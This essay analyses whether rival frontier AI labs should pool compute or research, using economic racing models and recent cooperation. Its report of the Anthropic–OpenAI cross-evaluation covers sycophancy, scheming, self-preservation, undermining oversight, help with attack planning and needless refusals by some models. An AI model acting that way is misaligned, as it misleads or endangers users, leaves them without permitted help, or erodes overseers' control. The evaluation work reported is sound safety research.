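# Pooling compute and research among competing AI labs: catastrophic risk, market power and safeguards

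## What labs could pool, and what they share already

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models, for three purposes: capability research, which makes models able to do more; safety research, which makes models less likely to cause serious harm; and serving customers. All three draw on the same chips, so chips being used to test a model for dangerous behaviour can't train its successor or earn revenue at the same time.

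Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large or irreversible harm from AI, including loss of human control over it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes models that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that deceive the people overseeing them, and unauthorised access to a model by states or other groups. Much of that harm would fall on people who neither own the lab nor buy from it. Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality and innovation below, the competitive level. Pooling among frontier labs might lower catastrophic risk, but it might also give them market power, since rivals can gain it by working together.

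### Why a lab acting alone may do too little

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them took care, yet each believes it gains by cutting corners. Companies invest in the safety of ordinary products because buyers will pay for it, courts award damages and regulators set rules. The three researchers think these incentives are weaker for AI, partly because buyers cannot tell how safe a complex model is. Careful development also takes money and time, and the delay is a serious disadvantage if the first company to market gains a lasting lead.

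This argument depends on companies gaining an advantage by moving first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and wait to see what the market wants. If the same is true of AI, the pressure to rush is weaker. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage and companies care only about profit. They do not think real companies care only about profit.

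They also name five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose cooperation goes unreturned, small gains for a company that cheats, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. One remedy they propose is joint work on common research and engineering problems. The conditions help in comparing pools, because some pools expose their members to much larger losses than others. A lab that lends a tenth of its compute to a common safety project can withdraw it if the others hold back, but it can't take back its best training methods once it has shared them.

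### The forms that pooling could take

Ordered roughly by how much each lab gives up, the things that labs could share are:

- Incident reports. A lab discloses a failure or a near miss so that others do not repeat it.
- Safety methods, such as techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, and the measures that show whether they worked.
- Mutual testing. Labs run tests for dangerous behaviour on one another's models, or build such tests together, in the hope that a second team catches what the first has stopped noticing.
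- Compute for safety work. Felstead expects this to help smaller labs and to keep safety testing from losing out when chips are short.
- Jointly built test models, which the labs create for evaluation and benchmarking.
- Capability findings: what a lab has learned about making models more able.
- Whole projects, with the members' compute and frontier development under one roof. OpenAI's charter, which promises help to a rival project under some conditions, points in this direction.

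Felstead's catalogue includes the items on this list up to and including the jointly built test models, and all of these serve safety. Exchanging capability findings and merging projects are much bigger steps, because they involve what the labs compete over.

Three arrangements matter most for the argument. In a safety pool, several labs contribute compute and staff solely for shared safety research. In a shared-research pool, labs share their capability findings with each other but still sell their products separately. In a full pool, labs combine their compute in a single project that does their frontier development.

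An agreement to slow down restricts what labs do rather than pooling their resources. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme in which a lab notifies its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them then stop developing models of that type until they have dealt with the danger. The notice is a shared incident report, but in the halt each lab keeps its own chips and findings and agrees to do less with them. The halt may still be a good idea, and Felstead thinks it could be the most useful intervention available, but it needs a justification separate from the case for pooling.

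Cooperation on safety is easily confused with an agreement to slow development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow frontier development until safety measures could catch up. Days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, said the talks were apparently about cooperation on safety, not a broader deal to slow or halt development.

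### Warnings, and one round of mutual testing

The main standing arrangement runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members, as Felstead listed them in 2025, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange warnings. The agreement covers model flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons, offensive hacking or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

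That last category is closest to commercial secrets. Learning that a rival's model has a new capability has some value to a competitor, because it suggests the capability is achievable. But the announcement doesn't mention exchanging the training methods behind a capability, so the agreement falls well short of a shared-research pool.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses, and planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The update gave no counts and no example of a warning that changed a release. The claim that the exchange has made models safer therefore depends on the members' own account, which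 may well be accurate but is hard to check.

The Forum also pools money for outside researchers, which doesn't require any lab to give up chips. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), it has allocated more than $10 million with the AI Safety Fund, which supports their work.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Anthropic's researchers looked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), help with harmful requests, whistleblowing, self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. Most of the effort went into an automated auditor, an agent built on Claude that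 invented scenarios and played them out in thousands of long conversations. Another Claude model then scored the results, with the tested model's identity hidden in nearly all cases.

They found no model egregiously misaligned. On most tests, OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly on misuse. They gave simulated users detailed help with tasks such as planning attacks on sporting events or shopping for nuclear materials, usually in response to a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. But o3's caution also led it to refuse needlessly more often, in about 4% of the transcripts in a set of extreme scenarios, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

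OpenAI (2025) put the two Claude models through tests in four areas:

- On keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, the Claude models slightly outperformed o3. They also matched its perfect score at protecting a secret password.
- On resisting jailbreaks they did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On factual questions they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.
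- On scheming, which means covertly working against the people in charge, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off.

The labs had only shallow access to each other's models. Both worked through the public interface open to any outside developer, though each relaxed some external safety filters so that the other's tests could run. Both tested only released models, and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August, was not among them. Anthropic could not use any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic did not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools best supported. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. That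 is possible, but ordinary commercial secrecy would have produced the same result.

The exercise is good evidence that fierce competitors can test each other's products and publish unflattering results, but weaker evidence that doing so lowers risk. Customers were already using the models, so any warning would have come late. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched what it was already working on, although it valued some scenarios that it would not have prioritised. Neither lab attempted a precise comparison, since each knew its own models better and used its own tools with little adaptation.

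In its report, OpenAI took the strong results of its reasoning models as a sign that reasoning helps "both in overall capabilities and in alignment and safety". If a single technique improves both, a pool that tries to confine itself to safety will sometimes produce capability findings anyway.

### Closer cooperation since, but no pooled compute

By early December 2026, no public report described rival frontier labs pooling compute, for safety or any other purpose. A private arrangement could exist, but labs have mostly cooperated in other ways. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists "compute-pooling arrangements" among the ways AI firms collaborate, but gives no example in its summary.

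The talks that Lehane disclosed are the most likely place to find pooling. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the cooperation but said it did not need the sort of antitrust exemption Amodei had suggested. A plan has emerged for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three labs have modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), relaying The Information, lists its intended tasks: supporting outside tests before a model's release, writing rules for incident reports, spelling out how labs should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accrediting auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority should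 run tests itself. These tasks all concern standards, and each lab would keep its own compute.

Even this limited cooperation has raised suspicions that it could harm competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else.

Independent evaluators have gained deeper access to unreleased models, but rival labs have not. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that assess or study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). That is far more than Anthropic saw in 2025. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,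 thezvi reports that OpenAI also supplies the compute for Apollo's tests, but complains that the access falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A frontier lab has therefore supplied compute to outsiders for safety work, but it receives none in return and the arrangement covers only its own models.

Two wider pledges follow the same pattern. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a "Paris call" that commits them to some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The White House accord on AI calls for each signatory to set up its own internal controls and hire its own external auditor; CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists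 the deadlines.

### Three labs and 300 units of compute

There is no compute pool to observe, so a simple example helps show what one would do. Suppose that labs A, B and C have 100 units of compute each, and that each lab uses 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for serving customers. Together they use 150 units for capability research, 15 for safety research and 135 for serving customers. These figures are invented for illustration.

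| Arrangement | Units in common | Units each lab keeps | What the labs exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0 | 100 | Warnings and occasional tests |
| Safety pool | 30 | 90 | Results of the common safety research |
| Shared-research pool | 0 | 100 | Capability findings |
| Full pool | 300 | 0 | Everything |

In the safety pool, each lab contributes 10 units, twice what it now uses for safety. Unless the lab buys more chips, at least 5 of those units must come from capability research or serving customers. Total safety compute rises from 15 units to 30 if the labs fold their existing safety work into the pool, or to 45 if they continue that work separately. In the shared-research pool, the labs share knowledge but not compute. The full pool puts all 300 units under one body, which would not have to keep the old split.

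Each pool can be judged by whether and how it lowers catastrophic risk, and by how much it weakens competition. A safety pool fails if the three labs end up with no more useful safety work than before, or if they treat its findings as permission to release sooner. A shared-research pool depends on labs rushing less once a lead is worth less, and it fails if all three simply reach dangerous capabilities earlier. A full pool ends the rivalry between A, B and C by merging them. It succeeds if the merged project spends the time it gains on safety, and fails if competition from a fourth lab keeps it hurrying.

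The harm to competition would be visible in prices, the quality and pace of new models, the number of independent lines of research, and that fourth lab's access to the chips, findings and customers it needs. A pool should be compared with three labs that already exchange warnings and have some experience testing each other's models, since they can do both without a pool.

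## How racing raises risk, and what sharing research would change

The case for a shared-research pool is that labs would hurry less if a lead were worth less. Judging that case requires knowing why labs hurry and how much each reason matters. Gan (2026) quantifies the reasons with an economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint from November. In the model, a lab gains by arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. It ignores the rest, called the hazard externality, because that danger falls on others.

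### What a month's delay is worth to a lab

Gan follows competing labs through a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A lab at full speed puts 50% into capability research, like labs A, B and C in the earlier example, and finishes in 18 months. A lab that puts in half that share takes only about 22 months, partly because compute keeps growing and a slower lab reaches each stage with more chips.

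Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety research lowers both dangers, and a year of it at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore lets labs learn more about safety before they reach the dangerous stages, but it also exposes them for longer to the models they already have. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and in Gan's calibration nobody would choose it.

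Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls if every lab arrives one month later. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of labs, here 3.
- r, the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. A payoff that comes a month sooner is worth that much more.
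- Π, the commercial prize for winning leadership of the market, and B, what each lab is worth at the end even if it doesn't win.
- π, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, or Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets it at 0.5, which makes the prize three times B.
- κ, the contest sensitivity, about 0.075 a month. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.

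A lab's payoff is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, times a discount for waiting, times what the lab expects to have at the end:

U = e^(−industry hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here T is the lab's arrival date and p is its chance of winning the prize. Suppose three labs are level and one considers arriving a month sooner.

1. Gan assigns each lab a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's extra month of speed adds V/3. The lab weighs this against its own stake. The other two labs would lose their stakes in the same catastrophe, but it ignores their loss.
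2. The lab gets its payoff a month earlier, which is worth r, or 0.25%.
3. Its chance of winning rises from one third at a rate of κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points a month. The prize is worth 3B, so this adds 0.05B to an expected value of 2B, a gain of 2.5%. For any number of labs the gain is κ(N−1)π/N.
4. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. That happens when V/3 = 2.75%, or V = 8.25%.

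Multiplying through by N gives the general condition. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan rounds the result for three labs to 8.3% a month. The hurdle is much lower under a rule that binds all the labs. If every lab arrives a month later, no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs together take all of V into account. They accept the delay if V ≥ r, and r is only 0.25% a month. The racing lab's hurdle, 8.25% before rounding, is 33 times as high. Of those 8.25 percentage points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.50 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

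These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, so the corresponding changes in the probability of catastrophe are smaller. If that probability were 75%, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the risk by at least about two percentage points, to 73%. Labs under a common rule would accept a month's delay that cut it by less than a tenth of a point.

Gan assumes that racing labs devote 50% of their compute to research, finds that a month is worth 8.3% at that share, and sets κ to whatever value balances the two sides, rather than measuring it in a market. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore what is left after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality. If the rest of the calibration is right, those two factors total 0.75%, far too little to explain labs racing at that pace. But a reader who doubts the 50% share or the assumed benefits of safety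 research has no independent reason to accept the 7.5-point figure.

### From assumptions to scenarios

Gan then changes the rules, the contest or the number of labs and works out what research share the labs would choose.

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
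| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which arrived at them by judgement. The rest of the table follows from those two figures and several others that Gan had to assume. Gan presents all these numbers as illustrations, not estimates of the real risk from AI.

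A common rule with no limit on delay nearly halts capability research for almost six years. It is hard to imagine companies or governments keeping to that. A rule that allows at most a year's delay is more plausible, and it reduces risk by about two-fifths as much.

Gan also recalibrates the model to a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the cut required under the common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. This reduction of 21 percentage points is still large, but smaller than the 69 points in the original calibration.

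The contest also matters less at this lower risk. In the 75% case, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if labs still ignore the danger to others, but only the last 39% if they already count all the danger they cause. The order matters because the contest and the labs' indifference multiply each other's effects: a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case. An arrangement that weakened the contest but left labs indifferent to the danger to others would therefore do less good if the risk is at the lower end.

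The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past the 50% share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because they are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, but they fall in the range where Gan's account of racing fails. The account also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the danger is then so concentrated that a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through the period faster.

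### If every lab shared every finding

Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source. All the labs would then share one research frontier, and any lab's research would advance it for everyone.

Sharing research ends the contest, because no lab can get ahead. If lab A finds a better training method, labs B and C get it too, and each lab's chance of winning is still one in three.

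Sharing research also removes the hazard externality, because it reduces a lab's gain from research to match its share of the danger. With separate frontiers, a lab that does a little more research adds a third of the hazard that the whole industry would add by doing the same, but keeps the whole gain in time. With a shared frontier, the lab adds the same hazard but advances the frontier only a third as far, since the other labs' contributions count equally. Its ratio of time saved to danger is then the same as the industry's, so it accepts a month's delay whenever V ≥ r. Without being ordered to, each lab chooses the pace that a common rule would have set, which is 0.06% research in the 75% case. If the labs kept separate frontiers and only the contest vanished, they would stop at 0.33%.

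Labs slow down here because research is no longer profitable. Gan counts this as a benefit because the labs in the calibration were doing far too much research. In any other industry, an economist would call it free-riding and consider it a problem, since firms that can't keep the benefits of research do too little of it. The case for a shared-research pool therefore depends on the danger being large enough that less capability research is beneficial.

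The result also depends on the labs cutting back their research. Gan sets the speed of the shared frontier by the average of the labs' research, so three labs that share everything and each put 50% into research progress no faster than one lab doing the same. Real labs would avoid repeating each other's work. If their findings never overlapped and their research added up, Gan's arrival formula would give three labs that stayed at 50% a takeoff period of about 12.5 months instead of 18. The labs in Gan's model would respond by doing less research, so the result would still hold. But the model leaves the revenue from serving customers out of a lab's payoff. Labs that need better models to earn that revenue might not cut back, and pooling would then bring the dangerous stages forward.

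Gan names three ways in which real sharing falls short of the ideal:

- Labs release findings late. The discoverer then has a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and part of the contest returns. At Gan's sensitivity, a lab six months ahead of two level rivals would have a 44% chance of the prize instead of 33%.
- Labs keep some research private. Work outside the shared frontier can win a lead, so each lab again has a reason to hurry. A lab could share its minor findings, hold back its best one and collect everyone else's.
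- Foreign rivals read what the labs publish. Gan's model has no foreign labs, so it can't show whether they would overtake the domestic ones or restart the race.

A pool that shared research only among its members would reveal less to foreign labs than open publication would. But it would have to keep its findings secret from outsiders, and it would do nothing to stop members from hiding research from one another. Gan treats complete publication as a benchmark and does not claim that labs would be transparent without enforcement.

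### When some labs stay outside

One lab that slows down alone achieves little in Gan's scenarios. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if the same rule bound all three labs. A lab that cuts its research only to 10% achieves a similar share, 30%, of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

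The rivals might not slow down at all. Their response depends on how large the prize (Π) is compared with what a lab keeps if it loses (B). With N labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down when Π/B is greater than N(N−2), and by speeding up when it is smaller. Gan's baseline has three labs and a ratio of 3, exactly on the dividing line. Nobody knows which side the actual industry is on. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that can divide their resources between speed and safety. According to their policy school's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), rivals should slow down when a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously.

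The 27% figure is for one lab acting alone among three, so it doesn't directly apply to a pool of two of them. Gan doesn't work through that case, but the same steps give a rough answer. Suppose labs A and B share everything, C stays outside and all three are equally far along. If A and B both arrive a month sooner, they add two-thirds of V to the industry's hazard. Each gains 0.25% from discounting and 1.25% from better odds, since each can now take the prize only from C. The total gain of 1.5% equals two-thirds of V when V is 2.25%, which is the hurdle for this pool. For m members among N labs, the hurdle is (Nr + κ(N−m)π)/m.

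| Labs that share everything, out of three | Hurdle for accepting a month's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 8.25% |
| Two | 2.25% |
| Three | 0.25% |

A partial pool might therefore remove much of its members' reason to rush. But the calculation holds only while all three labs are level, and C still faces the full 8.25%. If A and B slow down and C doesn't, C pulls ahead, and a catastrophe at C destroys the members' stakes as well as its own. The calculation also assumes that A and B hide nothing from each other. Leaving out a serious competitor would lose a large part of the benefit, though probably less than the 73% lost when one lab acts alone. Excluding a lab too weak to reach the dangerous stages would matter much less for safety, but that lab may have the greatest need for access to compete.

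Cooperation has also proved hard in simulations of these races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators who ran 43 sessions of a strategy game about AI. Players running technology firms generally ended up racing, often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and seldom cooperated unless someone imposed it from above. This is weak evidence about real labs, because the players were acting out roles and the facilitators were reporting their impressions, but it suggests that a voluntary pool would struggle to include every lab.

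### When knowing a rival's progress helps

Sharing research also reveals who is ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that this knowledge alone can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is then the probability that the project succeeds without disaster. "Enmity" ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give the following risks:

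- 0% if no team knows any capability, including its own.
- 33% if each team knows only its own capability.
- 42% if every team knows both.

A team that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own. Full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own strength when enmity and μ are both low.

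Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace much of this danger to the assumption in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states developing military technology and let luck affect who wins. Competitors that learn each other's capabilities then take more risks if they are close together and fewer if they are far apart. In their model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly settles the race.

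People who are behind may not relax. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. A company with lawyers and a reputation may behave differently from participants in an idealised game. But if lagging labs react the same way, publishing the ranking would make them more reckless.

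Both formal models have competitors choose their precautions once. A team that learns its rival's strength can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety improves at a steady rate g, against a maximum development speed of 1, and danger begins once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome then depends on an average measure of the danger from racing:

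- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety, because each gains by racing.
- Between that level and (1−g)α, both racing and keeping pace can sustain themselves. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above (1−g)α, keeping pace can sustain itself and constant racing can't, because racing has become too dangerous for the firms' own profits.

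With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, a firm holds back because it knows its rival would see it racing and race too. Labs in Gan's model can't respond to each other this way, because each sets its research share only once. This is why Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which it would.

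Each firm's threat to react depends on seeing what its rival is doing. If a new capability stays hidden until deployment, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, as long as the danger never climbs too high, mutual restraint survives only if the delay before rivals see a new capability is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the labs could report on internal progress. That would let labs see whether a rival was racing without giving them its findings or requiring a shared-research pool.

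Firms may keep racing even when they can see whether their rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh again study two firms, but in this model danger comes only from developing the technology, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the firms have little confidence that their rival is rational, they still race until disaster strikes. If they are highly confident, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

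These models give partly different results because they deal with different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong a rival is, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. A lab that announces a new capability tells its rivals that it is ahead. An evaluator who confirms that a lab has kept to an agreed pace gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about "capabilities of concern" look more like a capability announcement, although their safety value may well outweigh their effect on racing.

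Sharing findings should bring the labs' capabilities closer together, and the models of Gan and of Armstrong and colleagues differ most on how that affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams have full information, the winner's level of precaution is its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If sharing shrinks the lead to nothing, precautions fall to nothing too, because cutting safety is the only way left to win. In Gan's model, equal labs are the safe outcome, because they all arrive on the same date whatever any one of them does, and none can divert compute from safety. But labs in a shared-research pool would still sell separately. If each also decided how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it, they would have equal capabilities and could get ahead only by cutting safety. A pool would need common rules on testing and release to come close to Gan's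 result. But Armstrong and colleagues think sharing discoveries and merging projects could reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in all their cases, so a pool could reduce risk overall even in their model.

### Fewer labs and missing customers

In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. An additional lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and it lowers the share of the industry's hazard that each lab takes into account. The hurdle for accepting a month's delay is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Research rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four, which is the most that the fixed safety share allows.

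This comparison assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, and beyond three labs the incentive to race weakens. Gan calculated that total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five, but has not proved that it always does. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

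Going from three labs to two in Gan's model differs from a merger because each lab has its own fixed supply of compute, which disappears with the lab. A merged lab would keep both supplies and could move faster at any given research share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to modeling a merger, because they divide a fixed stock of industry resources among the firms. They too find that fragmentation raises the danger, by shifting resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, they find, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Each firm races because its rivals are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

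In that model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. Whether it also makes the technology more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety because developers can invest in both safety and capability. This offers some support for combining compute in a few projects, though the researchers say only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments".

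On safety grounds alone, most of these results favour fewer competitors, whereas competition policy usually starts from the opposite presumption. Gan's model cannot settle this conflict because it has no prices or customer demand. It also keeps the prize the same size as labs disappear. In a real market, the remaining firms might be able to charge more, which would make leading the market worth more. Gan's own checks suggest that the size of the prize matters. When the prize makes up 75% of what the labs stand to gain instead of 50%, three racing labs go to the maximum research share and the risk rises to 81%. When it makes up 25%, the risk falls to 49%. A merger that left two or more labs competing for a larger prize could therefore improve safety less than intended.

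Under the common rule, the share of compute serving customers rises from 45% to almost 95%. People would have ample access to existing models but would wait 51 months longer for stronger ones. Gan cautions that this trade-off does not by itself show that customers gain. The rule maximises the value of the labs' own stakes, so it leaves out customers' losses from delay or higher prices, as well as the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone outside the labs.

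## When a shared pool of safety compute lowers risk

A safety pool does little to reduce labs' reasons to hurry, because each lab keeps its capability findings to itself and can still win the prize by arriving first. The pool can change how much labs know about safety when they reach the dangerous stages of development. The effect depends on how much labs learn from the shared compute and how they respond once their models are safer to build.

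### What labs could do better together

Take labs A, B and C again, each with 5 of its 100 units in safety research. Suppose 3 of each lab's 5 units go to work the other two are also doing, such as building tests for the same dangerous behaviour. The labs then spend 9 units on a job that needs 3. A pool that did the job once would free 6 of their 15 safety units.

The saving lowers risk only if the freed units stay in safety research. Assume for the moment that the labs already read each other's safety results, so that only the use of compute changes:

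- If the 6 units stay in safety research, the amount of distinct safety work rises from 9 units to 15.
- If they go to customers, service improves slightly and the risk stays where it was.
- If they go to capability research, each lab's research share rises from 50% to 52%. By the formulas in Gan's racing model, the takeoff period then ends about a week sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises by about half a percentage point.

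Some repetition is also worth keeping, because a second team can catch an error the first missed. If two separate teams in the pool did the common work, the saving would be 3 units instead of 6.

Some experiments may be too large for one lab. A lab with 5 units of compute for safety can't run an experiment that needs 12, but labs that pool 15 units can. Researchers might, for example, train a large model with a hidden flaw and see whether their methods for finding such flaws still work at that size.

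A pool could also try the same method on several labs' models, since a result from one may not hold for another. This doesn't necessarily require pooled chips. The *Featured Research* page of the evaluator METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The companies also gave METR access to models and free tokens, the units of text used to meter a model's use. Free tokens let METR run finished models, but a pool could supply the chips to train and alter them.

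A pool would also spread findings faster, and the timing could matter a great deal. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which labs at full speed cross in the last 3 of 18 months. Suppose that in month 10 lab A finds a way to detect deception, but doesn't publish it until month 16. Labs B and C would already be in the most dangerous stretch when they got it, whereas in a pool they would have had it six months earlier.

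### Why doubling safety compute doesn't double learning

Gan measures the speed of safety learning, y, as

y = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/s₀)

where s is the share of compute in safety research and s₀ is the baseline share of 5%. The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns from studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share. If a lab doubles that share to 10%, y rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41, or about 1.21, so it learns 21% faster. To learn twice as fast it would have to put 45% of its compute into safety.

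Both the square root and the even split are assumptions. Doubling the share would speed up learning by only 4% if nine-tenths of it needed no dedicated compute, and by 41% if all of it needed dedicated compute.

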